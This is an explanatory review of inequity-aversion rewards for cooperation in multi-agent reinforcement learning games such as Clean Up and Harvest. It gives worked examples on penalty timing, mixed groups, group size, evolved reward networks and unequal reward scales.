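To reward contributions, a designer must first decide what counts as one. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since their agents all start out knowing that they should clean the river. The original, earnings-based penalty leaves agents to discover this. It needs only a record of who earned what, so a designer could use it in a game without knowing how the group ought to solve it. A contribution-based version for Harvest would need a new definition of contributing, such as leaving apples uneaten where few remain.

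## Why the timing of the penalty matters

According to Hughes and colleagues, a penalty based on earnings also promotes cooperation because it arrives early. The river fills with waste over many steps, and by the time the apples run out, an agent has little chance of tracing the loss to its earlier decision to stay in the orchard. The penalty begins as soon as the agent pulls ahead. Hughes and colleagues call it an "early warning system" and compare its effect to operant conditioning, in which prompt rewards and punishments shape an animal's behaviour. *Inequity aversion improves credit assignment in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper by many of the same researchers, centres on the claim that inequity aversion helps agents learn despite the long lag between free riding and its harm to the group.

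### Eighty steps of free riding

Suppose that early in training, the agents happen to clean a 100-cell river until waste covers 10% of it. One agent then goes to the orchard and eats an apple every five steps, while the other four neither eat nor clean. Waste builds up by one cell every two steps, so after 60 steps it covers 40% of the river and apples stop growing. For simplicity, the agent eats the last apple at that moment. The table uses β = 0.05 and a reward-trace decay factor of 0.96, as in the earlier estimate of the penalty for eating an apple.

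| Steps | Waste at the end | Apple growth at the end (share of top rate) | Apples eaten | Penalty | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 20% | 50% | 4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 21–40 | 30% | 25% | 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 41–60 | 40% | 0% | 4 | 4.3 | −0.3 |
| 61–80 | 40% | 0% | 0 | 3.3 | −3.3 |

A selfish agent's rewards give no sign of a problem for 60 steps. The agent eats more apples than its critic predicted, so the updates make it more likely to go to the orchard and stay there. If the critic estimates the orchard's value from its apples alone, it comes to predict that they will keep coming. At a discount factor of 0.99, that supply would be worth about 19 apples at the outset, but the true value is about 9. Rewards fall below the critic's prediction only after step 60, and the update then discourages whatever the agent was doing at that point, such as wandering around a bare orchard.

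The later loss of apples can still affect how the agent learns to make the earlier decision, but only through the critic. After one such episode, the critic gives a lower value to the situation just before the apples ran out. In a later episode, that lower value reduces the estimated value of the steps leading up to it, and so on back to the beginning. This takes many similar episodes. It also requires the critic's input to distinguish a river that is 20% waste from one that is 30% waste, but an agent deep in the orchard may not see the river at all.

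With the penalty, the agent's reward falls long before the apples run out. The agent eats four apples in each of the first three 20-step periods, but its reward is 2.6 in the first, 0.6 in the second, and negative in the third. The critic can therefore learn from rewards within the stretch that being far ahead is worth little. It then values the whole stretch at about zero instead of 9, because the discounted penalties almost exactly cancel the rewards from the apples.

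The penalty's early arrival makes learning easier, but the penalty isn't just an earlier signal of the same harm. It would be just as large if the other four agents had spent those 60 steps keeping the river completely clean, as long as they ate nothing. It also makes free riding less rewarding, even for an agent that understands the river perfectly. The selfish agents of Mohamed and colleagues could see the whole map, including every patch of waste, and still earned only about a quarter as much as inequity-averse groups. Seeing the river doesn't guarantee that an agent learns how it works, but seeing the whole map clearly didn't make up for the lack of a penalty.

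The early warning gives an agent a prompt reason to stop eating, but any reward for cleaning still comes late.

### Delaying the penalty

To test the argument, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. In Clean Up, they delayed the penalty for being ahead, and it no longer benefited the group. In Harvest, they delayed the penalty for being behind, and agents no longer policed overeating effectively. In the text of the paper, they write that the Clean Up result "suggests" an important role for credit assignment, but in the results caption they present that role as established.

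The caution is justified, because delaying the penalty changes its effect. With a delay of 50 steps in the example above, the agent's rewards for the first 50 steps are identical to those of a selfish agent. Its lead is largest at step 60, but the penalty for that lead arrives at step 110. By then the agent may have gone to the river and the others may have started eating. In that case, the agent loses reward for a lead it no longer has, and the update may make cleaning less likely. Discounting over 50 steps also reduces the penalty by about 40%.

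Delaying the penalty also makes it harder for the critic to predict. Agents in the original experiment could observe everyone's current traces, which help predict a prompt penalty but are much less useful for predicting one based on traces from 50 steps ago. This may be the least important difference, because Mohamed and colleagues' agents saw a map of players, apples, waste and other features but no traces, and a prompt penalty still greatly increased their returns.

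The experiment shows that the penalty has to arrive while it still fits the agent's situation, but not that a prompt penalty works by solving the credit assignment problem. A badly timed penalty could fail even if the prompt one worked purely by making free riding less profitable. The Harvest result has the same weakness. The penalty there leads agents to fine those who are ahead, so if it came late, they would fine agents that may already have stopped overeating. That could ruin cooperation even among agents that traced rewards to their causes perfectly.

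A useful control would keep the penalty late but show agents the old traces used to calculate it, and raise β to offset the discounting. The critic could then predict each penalty, but the agent would still have to connect it with apples eaten 50 steps earlier. If cooperation returned, unpredictable or weakened penalties probably caused the original failure.

A more direct control would keep the penalty fixed and vary how quickly waste affects the orchard. If the penalty helps by compensating for this delay, its advantage over selfish learning should be large when the orchard responds slowly and small when it responds at once. If the penalty mainly changes what is profitable, it should help in both cases. Hughes and colleagues report neither control, so how much credit assignment contributes is unknown.

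### Looking back and looking ahead

The trace makes a prompt penalty possible by counting only what agents have already earned, but this can penalise an agent for being lucky. If two agents clean equally and one happens to find three apples on its way back, that agent counts as ahead and loses reward. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their agents rely on outcomes instead of predictions, and Wei and colleagues criticise such backward-looking agents for doing badly in games with a lot of chance.

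While a cleaner works, its trace shrinks towards zero, even though it may soon have plenty to eat. An agent in the orchard therefore seems further ahead of the cleaner than it will be over the next few hundred steps. Mohamed and colleagues think this is why agents under a strong penalty stop eating altogether.

Their remedy is to add a look-ahead to each trace. When agent $i$ compares itself with agent $j$, it replaces $j$'s trace $e_j$ with

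$$x_j = e_j + w\,\gamma\,V_i(o_j), \qquad w = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

Here $o_j$ is agent $j$'s next observation, and $V_i(o_j)$ is the value that agent $i$'s critic gives it. In effect, agent $i$ estimates how well it would do from $j$'s position. It adds the same kind of term to its own trace.

The factor $w$ puts the two parts on the same scale. If an agent earns $\rho$ per step indefinitely, its discounted future reward is $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, but its trace settles at $\rho/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. Multiplying the discounted future reward by $w$ gives the trace value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a trace factor $\gamma\lambda = 0.96$, $w$ is 0.25.

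Suppose an eater has a trace of 4 and a cleaner has a trace of 0. The eater's critic predicts a further reward of 4 from the eater's own position in a nearly bare orchard and 16 from the cleaner's position. The look-ahead adds about 1 to the eater's score and about 4 to the cleaner's, so the lead shrinks from 4 to about 1. If the critic instead assigned a higher value to the eater's position, the same calculation would widen the lead, so the correction depends on how accurately the critic predicts the results of cleaning.

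Mohamed and colleagues tested the look-ahead mainly with agents that estimate one another's rewards. In groups of five that could see the whole map, the look-ahead doubled the collective return of inequity-averse agents, to 1,353 ± 93. The poorest agent earned 252, compared with 96 in groups that used true rewards and no look-ahead. Each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, which no other kind of agent in that comparison achieved.

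The researchers suggest, but have not directly tested, that true rewards were an obstacle, since groups with true rewards earned only 964. However, if the look-ahead doubled the return, agents with estimated rewards and no look-ahead must have earned about 680, less than agents with true rewards. The look-ahead is therefore the more likely source of the advantage for groups of five.

The gain from the look-ahead also depends on group size. Groups of seven agents earned 1,006 ± 133 with the look-ahead and 1,069 ± 116 without it, using the same penalty weights. Groups of three earned 664 ± 213 with estimated rewards and the look-ahead, no better than the 820 ± 37 earned with true rewards and no look-ahead. These inconsistent results suggest that the traces' misjudgement of cleaners is not the main obstacle in every group.

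In Clean Up, groups of five altruistic agents collected about 290 fewer apples with the look-ahead. Mohamed and colleagues explain that it rewards an altruist for benefits the others have not yet received. An altruist with an optimistic critic can therefore be rewarded for apples that never grow. Inequity aversion with the look-ahead compares agents' prospects, so this optimism largely cancels out if the critic is equally optimistic about each position.

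### When agents see only part of the map

That condition is hard to meet when agents have the usual 15-by-15 window. An agent at the river may see only water and waste, while an agent in the orchard sees apples. A critic that takes one window at a time as input can then give the two positions very different values, even though what both agents will eat depends on the same river and orchard.

Inequity-averse groups that used the look-ahead collapsed under these conditions. Agents without memory harvested nothing in Clean Up, even after Mohamed and colleagues retuned them for the smaller view. The correlation between estimated and true rewards remained between 0.98 and 0.99, so poor estimates of one another's rewards did not cause the collapse.

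Two further tests suggest that the look-ahead kept groups from harvesting apples. When the researchers removed it and kept the same penalty weights, groups harvested 111 apples on average. When agents received the true rewards, groups harvested 573 without the look-ahead and none with it. The 573 comes from a setting chosen specifically for those agents, so the look-ahead may not explain the whole difference. The low average of 111 suggests that the penalty weights were also a poor fit without the look-ahead.

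Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the critic's estimates are wrong when it is given another agent's window, so the penalty responds to a gap that does not exist. This could stop agents from eating. With the earlier numbers, suppose two agents have equal traces, and the critic's estimate is 16 for a window full of apples and 4 for a window full of water. The agent in the orchard counts as ahead by about 3 and is penalized before it has eaten anything. It could avoid the penalty by staying away from the apples.

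Agents with memory did somewhat better, harvesting about 400 apples with the look-ahead. Memory lets a critic combine current and earlier observations, so we would expect this partial recovery if narrow windows caused the problem. Mohamed and colleagues propose judging another agent's prospects from memory instead of from a single window, but they have not built such a version.

### Comparing whole futures

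Once an episode ends, Wei and colleagues' algorithm adds up the discounted rewards that each agent earned from each step onward. It puts these sums into the combined utility for altruism and fairness, and uses the result in place of the agent's own return when it updates the actor and the critic. This avoids both the trace and the guess about the future.

Suppose that cleaning at some step leads to discounted future rewards of 10 for the cleaner and 12 for its partner, while staying in the orchard leads to 6 and 1. With the weights that Wei and colleagues used in Clean Up, cleaning is worth 11.4 to the agent and staying is worth 1.8. The comparison covers everything the two agents earn from that step on, so it doesn't depend on the cleaner's low recent earnings or on whether the two eat at the same moment.

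Timing matters for an inequity-averse agent because reward gaps that would cancel over a whole episode do not cancel if the agent is penalized for each one as it appears. It would not matter for a simple altruist, because adding a share of the partner's reward at every step gives the same total as adding that share of the partner's summed reward at the end.

However, using whole futures brings back the credit assignment problem, because the sum that follows a cleaning action includes every later apple, and many of those have nothing to do with the action. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that rewards unconnected to an agent's own behaviour make the signal noisy and slow learning. In Clean Up, their agents learned more slowly at first than some of the others, but their returns kept rising until the end of training and finished well above the rest.

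Agents can therefore start cleaning without a prompt penalty, at least in pairs, where each agent's actions have a large effect on what happens next. It is unclear how much looking ahead contributed, because the utility also includes altruism, which on its own made pairs clean more. Wei and colleagues did not try the same utility with reward traces, or the Fehr–Schmidt penalty with future returns. Either experiment would separate the effect of looking ahead from the effect of caring about the partner.

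## Groups in which only some agents mind being ahead

In almost all the groups described so far, every agent had the same preferences. When only some agents dislike being ahead, the others can exploit them, because the penalty restrains only the agents that have it.

### A cleaner among free riders

Suppose two agents in a group of five have β = 0.05 and the other three are selfish. The selfish agents stay in the orchard, where their reward traces settle at about 4, while the two averse agents clean and have traces of 0. The cleaners are ahead of nobody, so they incur no penalty and receive the same reward a selfish agent would in their place. Selfish agents unlearn cleaning because the apples come late and mostly go to others, and the averse cleaners now have the same reasons to stop.

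Even a cleaner that eats a single apple is penalized. The apple puts it 1 ahead of the other cleaner, which lowers its reward by about 0.01 per step, although it is still 3 behind each selfish agent. The selfish agents are further ahead of both cleaners but receive no penalty.

Every agent in Clean Up has a fining beam, but the cleaners have no incentive to fine the free riders. With α = 0, a free rider's lead does not reduce a cleaner's reward. Fining a free rider would put the cleaner about 45 ahead of it, which would reduce the cleaner's reward on that step by 0.56, in addition to the 1 point it loses by firing.

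Hughes and colleagues varied the number of averse agents in their Clean Up groups. They plot the outcomes without printing the values, and the strength of their conclusion varies. They write in the results that a group needs "sufficiently many" averse agents, and in the discussion that averse agents must make up a large proportion of the group. Among the method's limitations, they call the agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation required every agent in the group to be averse. All three statements imply that one or two averse agents can't keep a group of five cooperating, but they leave it unclear whether four could.

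This is puzzling because two agents did most of the cleaning even when all five were averse, so two averse agents might be expected to clean enough to feed three selfish ones. A likely explanation is that the aversion matters most in the agents that are eating. Averse eaters, unlike selfish ones, have a reason to leave some apples for a returning cleaner. Hughes and colleagues do not report how much the cleaners in mixed groups ate, which would help to test this explanation.

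### How many free riders a contributor will tolerate

For the token game, Fehr and Schmidt worked out exactly how many free riders a contributor will put up with. Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ players give nothing, whatever the others do, and that the rest all give the same amount. Each token in the pot returns $a$ to every player. If one contributor holds back a token, she gains $1-a$. She also moves one token closer to each free rider, which is worth $\alpha k/(n-1)$ to her, but she moves one token ahead of each of the other $n-k-1$ contributors, which costs her $\beta(n-k-1)/(n-1)$. She has no reason to hold back if

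$$(1-a) + \alpha\,\frac{k}{n-1} - \beta\left(1-\frac{k}{n-1}\right) \le 0$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{k}{n-1} \le \frac{a+\beta-1}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With no free riders, this is the earlier condition $a+\beta\ge 1$. Each free rider means one fewer person she would dislike being ahead of and, if α is above zero, one more person she dislikes being behind.

With five players, 20 tokens each, $a = 0.4$, β = 0.9 and α = 0, the limit is 0.3/0.9, or one third of the four others, so a contributor tolerates one free rider but not two. With one free rider, she ends with 32 tokens and the free rider with 52. If she also stops giving, she gets 44 while the three remaining contributors get 24 each. Her lead of 20 over three of the four others averages 15, which lowers her utility by 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, to 30.5. That is less than the 32 she gets by contributing, so she keeps contributing.

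Envy changes her decision. With α = 0.5, being 20 behind the free rider lowers her utility to 29.5 if she contributes. If she stops, she draws level with the free rider and her utility is still 30.5, so she stops. The table gives the β that a contributor needs, again with $a = 0.4$.

| Free riders among the four others | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
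| 2 | 1.20 | 1.70 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 3.90 | 5.40 |

If people's β is always below 1, as Fehr and Schmidt assume, nobody in this game will keep contributing alongside more than one free rider, and nobody with an α of 1 will keep contributing alongside any. Five players with β = 0.7 and α = 0 can all contribute everything, but if a selfish player replaces one of them, each of the others does better by stopping (33.5) than by continuing (32). A single selfish player can thus end all contributions, because after one of the others stops, the rest face two free riders and have even more reason to stop.

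This should happen in most groups of people. Fehr and Schmidt roughly estimate that only 40% of people have a β as high as 0.6, so only about 1% of randomly chosen groups of five would contain no free rider. In the public goods experiments without punishment that they collected, 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the final round.

A designer can give learning agents a higher β than people have, but in Clean Up a strong penalty can also stop agents from eating. The token game suggests a conflict, though it is only a loose guide to Clean Up. Tolerating two free riders in the token game takes a β of 1.2, and by the earlier estimate, a lone eater in Clean Up is better off not eating once the effective weight exceeds 1.

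### One agent that fines the others

Envy makes contributors quicker to give up when all they can do about free riders is stop giving. When they can punish, it helps. Suppose that taking a point from another player costs the punisher $c$ points. Fehr and Schmidt show that a single player can keep everyone else contributing, even if the others are all selfish, provided that this player has $a+\beta\ge1$ and

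$$c < \frac{\alpha}{(n-1)(1+\alpha)}$$

Such a player is willing to contribute if the others do, and dislikes being behind so much that they will pay to punish anyone who doesn't. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, with groups of four and a $c$ of about 0.2, a lone enforcer would need an α above 1.5. Two enforcers, each with an α of 1, would also be enough.

Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61% of random groups of four would contain enough enforcers. Without punishment, all four members would need a β of at least 0.6, and fewer than 3% of groups would meet that condition. The 61% depends on their assumption that the people who most dislike being behind also most dislike being ahead. If the two weights are unrelated, as they were among the students that Blanco and colleagues tested, the same calculation gives about 24%.

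In Clean Up and Harvest, $c$ is much lower, at 0.02, because an agent gives up 1 point to take 50 from another. In a group of five, the formula requires an α of only about 0.09. The token game differs from both, but Hughes and colleagues found that one agent in five that was averse to being behind was enough in Harvest. It fined the agents that ate too many apples, and the apples lasted.

They suggest that the fines work in Harvest partly because an agent can avoid the enforcer by cooperating. For example, an agent that flees a crowded patch lets the apples there grow back. In Clean Up, fleeing the beam does not remove any waste.

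Enforcement by learning agents also reduces the group's total reward. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, the threat of punishment is enough, so nobody has to punish as long as everyone contributes. Learning agents discover the threat by being hit, and each hit reduces the group's reward as much as leaving 51 apples uneaten. Hughes and colleagues call the cooperation in Harvest grossly inefficient for this reason. Groups averse to being ahead avoided these losses in Clean Up, but most or all of their members had to have the aversion.

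### Larger groups

Advantageous inequity aversion may not work in a larger group, even when every agent has it. Hughes and colleagues expected their method to scale to large populations more easily than methods that model other agents' behaviour, but their Clean Up experiments used groups of five. Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of three, five and seven on a map of the same size. In the table, returns are group totals per episode, and altruistic agents are those rewarded for the others' earnings.

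| Agents | Selfish return | Inequity-averse return | Per inequity-averse agent | Poorest inequity-averse agent | Altruistic return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 ± 206 | 820 ± 37 | 273 | 216 | 1,010 ± 19 |
| 5 | 248 ± 198 | 964 ± 107 | 193 | 96 | 1,530 ± 289 |
| 7 | 313 ± 193 | 345 ± 296 | 49 | 11 | 2,609 ± 298 |

Inequity aversion more than doubled the return of groups of three and nearly quadrupled that of groups of five, but it made little difference to groups of seven. Altruistic groups of seven gathered more than seven times as many apples as inequity-averse ones, so the orchard could have supplied far more. Results for the inequity-averse groups of seven varied greatly from run to run, as the wide interval around 345 shows, so some may have cooperated while others failed to.

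Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an inequity-averse agent in a larger group can be behind more others, and that true rewards exaggerate each gap, but they say they have not isolated this mechanism. The first part of the explanation cannot apply in Clean Up, because their search selected α = 0 and β = 0.03 for groups of both three and seven. With α at zero, an agent loses nothing for being behind. Even with a positive α, the formula divides the total shortfall by the number of others, so a larger group would not by itself increase the penalty.

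The penalty may instead have been too weak for seven agents. If two agents do all the cleaning and the rest eat equally, each eater is ahead of half the others in a group of five but only a third of them in a group of seven. Each apple then adds a third less to the eater's total penalty. A cleaner in the larger group also competes with more agents for the apples its work produces.

The groups of seven that estimated one another's rewards provide some support for this. The search gave them a β of 0.1, more than three times that of the failing groups, with an α of only 0.003, and they earned 1,069 without the look-ahead. But they also differed from the failing groups in the source of their rewards. Giving true-reward groups of seven the same β of 0.1 would be a direct test. The search may have missed a stronger penalty that usually works, because it chose each setting on just three random seeds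 and favoured settings with consistent results.

The decline also occurs in Escape Room, where some agents must give up reward to open a door for the rest. Inequity-averse groups of ten with true rewards scored 3.8 out of a possible 45, although groups of five had reached the best possible score.

### Groups with a range of preferences

Every agent in a group can also be somewhat generous, but some more than others. Hughes and colleagues point out that a designer also has to set the mix of preferences. McKee and colleagues (2020) varied this mix using target ratios instead of inequity aversion. The targets ranged from 0° (everything for the agent itself) through 45° (equal rewards) to 90° (everything for the others).

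Agents trained in populations of 30, with five drawn at random for each episode, so an agent could not settle into a role with fixed partners. In 12 populations, all the agents had the same target. In another 80, the targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°.

The published returns appear to be totals for all 30 agents, because dividing them by 30 gives values close to the median returns in the same paper. The table therefore also gives an estimated return for a group of five. The equality score ranges from near 0 to 1 and means little when the group earns almost nothing.

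| Targets in the population | Published return | Estimate for a group of five | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | −9.9 | −2 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 1.1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 563.8 | 94 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | −0.1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 2.0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 6.3 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 318.5 | 53 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,938.5 | 323 | 0.87 |

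The mixed populations with an average of 75° earned over three times as much as the uniform altruists and shared the reward far more evenly. McKee and colleagues attribute the altruists' low equality to preferences that can't all be satisfied. Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agents have to eat them. A few agents ended up with most of the reward while the rest worked for them.

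McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the better results, but in Clean Up the evidence is weak. Nobody trained a population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the advantage could come from the average target instead of the spread of targets. The only average tested in both uniform and mixed populations was 45°, and both earned almost nothing. McKee and colleagues also report that mixed populations had a higher median return overall, 14.4 against 4.2, but that comparison pools populations with different averages. Among the mixed populations, they found no significant sign that a wider spread helped more when the average was high.

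McKee and colleagues chose the strength of the social reward using uniform altruists, so tuning does not explain the advantage of the 75° populations. But that choice may have put the 45° populations at a disadvantage.

These experiments do not show that generous agents can make up for selfish ones. With an average of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, about 95% of agents would have targets between 60° and 90°, so almost all would want the others to earn more than they did. Populations with an average of 60° earned about a sixth as much, and those with averages of 45° or less, which contained more selfish agents, earned almost nothing. This fits Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that most of the group must share the preference, although aiming for a target ratio is a different motive from disliking being ahead.

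Within a successful population, the more generous agents, those with higher targets, also earned less relative to the others in their group. McKee and colleagues recorded 100 episodes from a population with an average target of 75°. For each extra degree in its target, an agent cleaned about 1.7 more units of waste per episode. Agents with higher targets were also more likely to leave for the river while they could still see apples.

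### How such a preference could evolve

If generous agents earn less than the others in their group, a process that copies the most successful individuals should eliminate generosity. Wang and colleagues tested which kinds of selection could preserve it. Instead of setting α and β by hand, they gave agents a small neural network that turned the group's recent rewards into an intrinsic reward, and let its weights evolve:

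$$u_i = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2, \qquad h_m = \max\Big(0,\; b_m + \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_{mk}\,e_k\Big)$$

Here $e_1$ is agent $i$'s own reward trace, and $e_2$ to $e_5$ are the traces of the other four. The hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ each take a weighted sum of the traces, add a constant and replace a negative result with zero. The intrinsic reward is the sum of the two units' outputs, weighted by $v$. If a unit had a positive weight on the agent's own trace and negative weights on the others', its output could increase with the agent's lead, and a negative $v$ for that unit would turn the lead into a penalty. The network could therefore have evolved to penalize an agent for being ahead of the group's average.

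Wang and colleagues trained a population of 50 agents, each of which learned to play by reinforcement learning. On a slower timescale, agents with low returns copied the settings of more successful ones, with occasional random changes. The table shows how each arrangement performed in Clean Up.

| Who plays together | Evolved reward network | What selects the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
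| Random agents | None | – | Return near zero |
| Random agents | One per agent | The agent's own return | Return near zero |
| Agents that clean similar amounts | None | – | Return near zero |
| Agents that clean similar amounts | One per agent | The agent's own return | High return |
| Random agents | One shared by the group | The group's return | High return |

With random partners and individual selection, the reward networks became selfish. An agent whose network encouraged cleaning would have fed four others and made their networks more likely to spread.

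Matching agents by how much they had cleaned in the previous episode meant that cleaners shared the benefits of their work mainly with other cleaners, so a network that encouraged cleaning could raise its owner's return. Matching did not work without an intrinsic reward, because the agents did not learn to clean and there were no cleaners to match. Matching also needs an accurate record of who has cleaned, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is not usually available in such games.

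The last arrangement needed no such record. All five players in an episode used the same reward network, drawn from a separate population. Reward networks were selected on the group's total return, while policies were still selected on each agent's individual return. This worked as well as matching, and as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand.

Both successful arrangements limit the exploitation that ruins mixed groups. Matching keeps most free riders away from cleaners, and a shared network ensures that no agent has a more selfish reward function than the others. The experiment does not show how a single generous agent could establish itself among selfish ones. Wang and colleagues compare a shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread because the groups that hold it do well.

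They also tried networks that used the agents' predictions of future reward instead of their reward traces. A shared network of this kind still did better than no intrinsic reward, but it was generally less stable and produced lower returns than one that used traces. They think this is because the predictions are useless until the agents have learned to make them well.

The successful network in Clean Up did not evolve an aversion to being ahead. One of the two weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ ended near zero, so only one unit had much effect on the output, and the weights on the traces tended to be positive. A unit with only positive weights adds up everyone's recent rewards and cannot detect a lead. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding, which is closer to altruism. Selection was based on the group's total return, which does not directly reward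 equality, and rewards were less evenly divided in Clean Up than in Harvest.

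## Whose rewards are compared, and who can see them

The reward networks that Wang and colleagues evolved and the penalty that Hughes and colleagues set by hand both use a record of what every agent has earned. Both methods therefore assume that a unit of reward means the same for every agent and that each agent can read the others' rewards. These assumptions hold in the standard game, where every apple is worth 1 and one program hands out all the rewards, but they often fail elsewhere.

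### Two agents that behave the same

Suppose agents A and B share the cleaning equally and each eat an apple every five steps, but an apple is worth 1 to A and 2 to B. The table shows their average rewards and penalties per step at β = 0.05, with the illustrative decay factor of 0.96.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B, eating half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the game | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
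| Reward trace | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Penalty for being ahead | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Subjective reward | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

B has taken no more apples than A and done at least as much of the work, yet the penalty removes more than half of its reward. B would end up with more reward if it ate half as many apples, even though its eating did not harm A. If the agents were also penalized for being behind, A would lose reward too. At α = 0.05 it would lose 0.25 per step, which is more than it earns.

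The number of points a designer assigns to an apple is arbitrary. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which actions are best for it, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out. A selfish agent therefore plays the same way whether apples are worth 1 or 2. An inequity-averse agent may play differently, because scaling its rewards changes how they compare with everyone else's.

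Different starting points cause the same problem. Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, he gets five years and the partner gets three, so the betrayer looks like the victim if only the sentences are compared.

### Unequal agents in Coins and Harvest

Demir and colleagues tested the penalty with unequal agents in two games, Coins and Harvest, but not in Clean Up. In Coins, two agents collect red and blue coins. Any coin is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2. In the unequal version, one agent gets 1.5 per coin and the other gets 0.5. The losses scale with these rewards, so the high-reward agent loses 3 when its partner takes one of its coins, and the low-reward agent loses 1. In the unequal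 version of Harvest, five agents get 1.5 per apple and five get 0.5. The beam there removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it.

The penalty worked well in the equal versions of both games, but in the unequal Harvest, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the apples to the high-reward agents. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty for being behind, which is weighted by α. Their weights, α = 3 and β = 0.05, support this explanation. If all ten agents ate one apple every ten steps, a low-reward agent would earn 0.05 per step and lose about 1.5 for being behind, while a high-reward agent would earn 0.15 and lose only about 0.03 for being ahead.

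Under the formula, a low-reward agent has no reason to stand still, since eating an apple would narrow the gap. The agents evidently didn't learn this, perhaps because their losses depended so much on what the five high-reward agents were eating.

In Coins, the penalty produced some cooperation but worked least well on the high-reward agent. β is the more likely cause here. With the weights and decay factor in that experiment, an agent that stays ahead loses about 0.92 in total for each point added to its lead. In the equal game, taking the partner's coin gains 1 point and adds 3 to the lead, for a net loss of about 1.75. The high-reward agent gains 1.5 and adds only 2.5 to its lead, because its partner loses just 1 point, so its net loss is about 0.8. The penalty therefore deters the high-reward agent less than half as much.

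In the same game, α gives the low-reward agent a reason to defect. When that agent is behind, taking its own coin narrows the gap by 0.5, but taking its partner's coin narrows it by 3.5. These calculations only suggest how each weight contributed, because Demir and colleagues do not report runs that use only one weight at a time.

Agents with a target ratio, the alternative McKee and colleagues introduced, had a similar problem in Harvest. Low-reward agents aimed their beams specifically at high-reward agents because this reduced the gap between their rewards.

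### Rescaling each agent's earnings

To correct for unequal rewards, Demir and colleagues measure each agent's trace against its own range:

$$\text{rescaled trace of } i = \frac{e_i - L_i}{H_i - L_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is agent $i$'s current trace, and $L_i$ and $H_i$ are the lowest and highest values it has reached so far. If A and B eat at the same times, B's trace is always twice A's, so their rescaled traces are equal and neither agent incurs a penalty. Subtracting the minimum also removes differences in starting point, such as the prisoner's extra five years.

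They also multiply both α and β by a number specific to each agent, arguing that agents with more influence over the game should meet a higher standard, much as people with higher incomes pay higher tax rates. The multiplier was 12 for the high-reward agent and 4 for the low-reward agent in Coins, and 6 and 4 in Harvest.

With these two changes, and a third that limits whose traces an agent can see, both agents in Coins learned to collect only their own coins. In Harvest, both types of agent collected apples, and they used their beams less than under the standard penalty. The experiments combined all three changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A designer has to choose the multipliers by hand, although Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn them.

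In Clean Up, rescaling could penalize a cleaner instead of a free rider. Suppose a cleaner eats one apple per visit to the orchard, so its trace has never risen above 1. A free rider's trace has been as high as 8 and is now 5. Just after the cleaner eats, its rescaled trace is 1 and the free rider's is about 0.6, so the cleaner counts as ahead and incurs the penalty. Rescaling does not distinguish between an agent that gets little reward from each apple and one that seldom gets an apple. Coins and Harvest do not require some agents to work away from the food, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

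Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, remove the unit of reward without referring to an agent's past range. Their agents maximise a weighted sum of the logarithms of everyone's expected returns. Agent $i$'s update then weights an action by

$$\sum_j c_{ij}\,\frac{A_j}{V_j}$$

where $V_j$ is agent $j$'s expected return from the start of the episode and $A_j$ is how much better than expected the action turned out for $j$. The number $c_{ij}$ is 1 for the agent's own term and sets how much it cares about the others in the remaining terms. Doubling the value of $j$'s apples doubles both $A_j$ and $V_j$, so their ratio stays the same.

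In a version of Clean Up with seven agents and 100-step episodes, groups with this objective ate about 120 apples, compared with about 40 for groups that maximised the plain sum of returns. They also shared the apples much more evenly. Apples were worth the same to every agent, so the experiment did not test whether the method works with unequal rewards. The logarithm also requires positive returns, and fines can push returns to zero or below. The agents still need information about one another's rewards.

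### When some agents value apples at 2

Mohamed and colleagues tested unequal rewards in Clean Up by making each apple worth 2 to two of the five agents. They kept the settings they had chosen when every apple was worth 1.

The two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and ended with about twice the return. They would have eaten less if the penalty had worked as in the example of A and B. The same pattern held for altruistic agents. No kind of agent left the high-value agents fewer apples to equalise rewards, or more because they gained more from each one.

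A weak penalty on being ahead would explain why the inequity-averse agents did not hold back. At β = 0.03, the weight selected for groups of three and seven, B would keep 0.25 per step by eating at the full rate and only 0.20 by eating at half that rate. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a better test would use a strong penalty.

### Why rewards are usually private

Hughes and colleagues' agents observe everyone's reward traces at every step, so they need the others' rewards even after training. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but elsewhere a reward is usually a number inside one agent's learning process that no other agent can read. Mohamed and colleagues compare this to people, who cannot see how rewarding an experience is for someone else. They add that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

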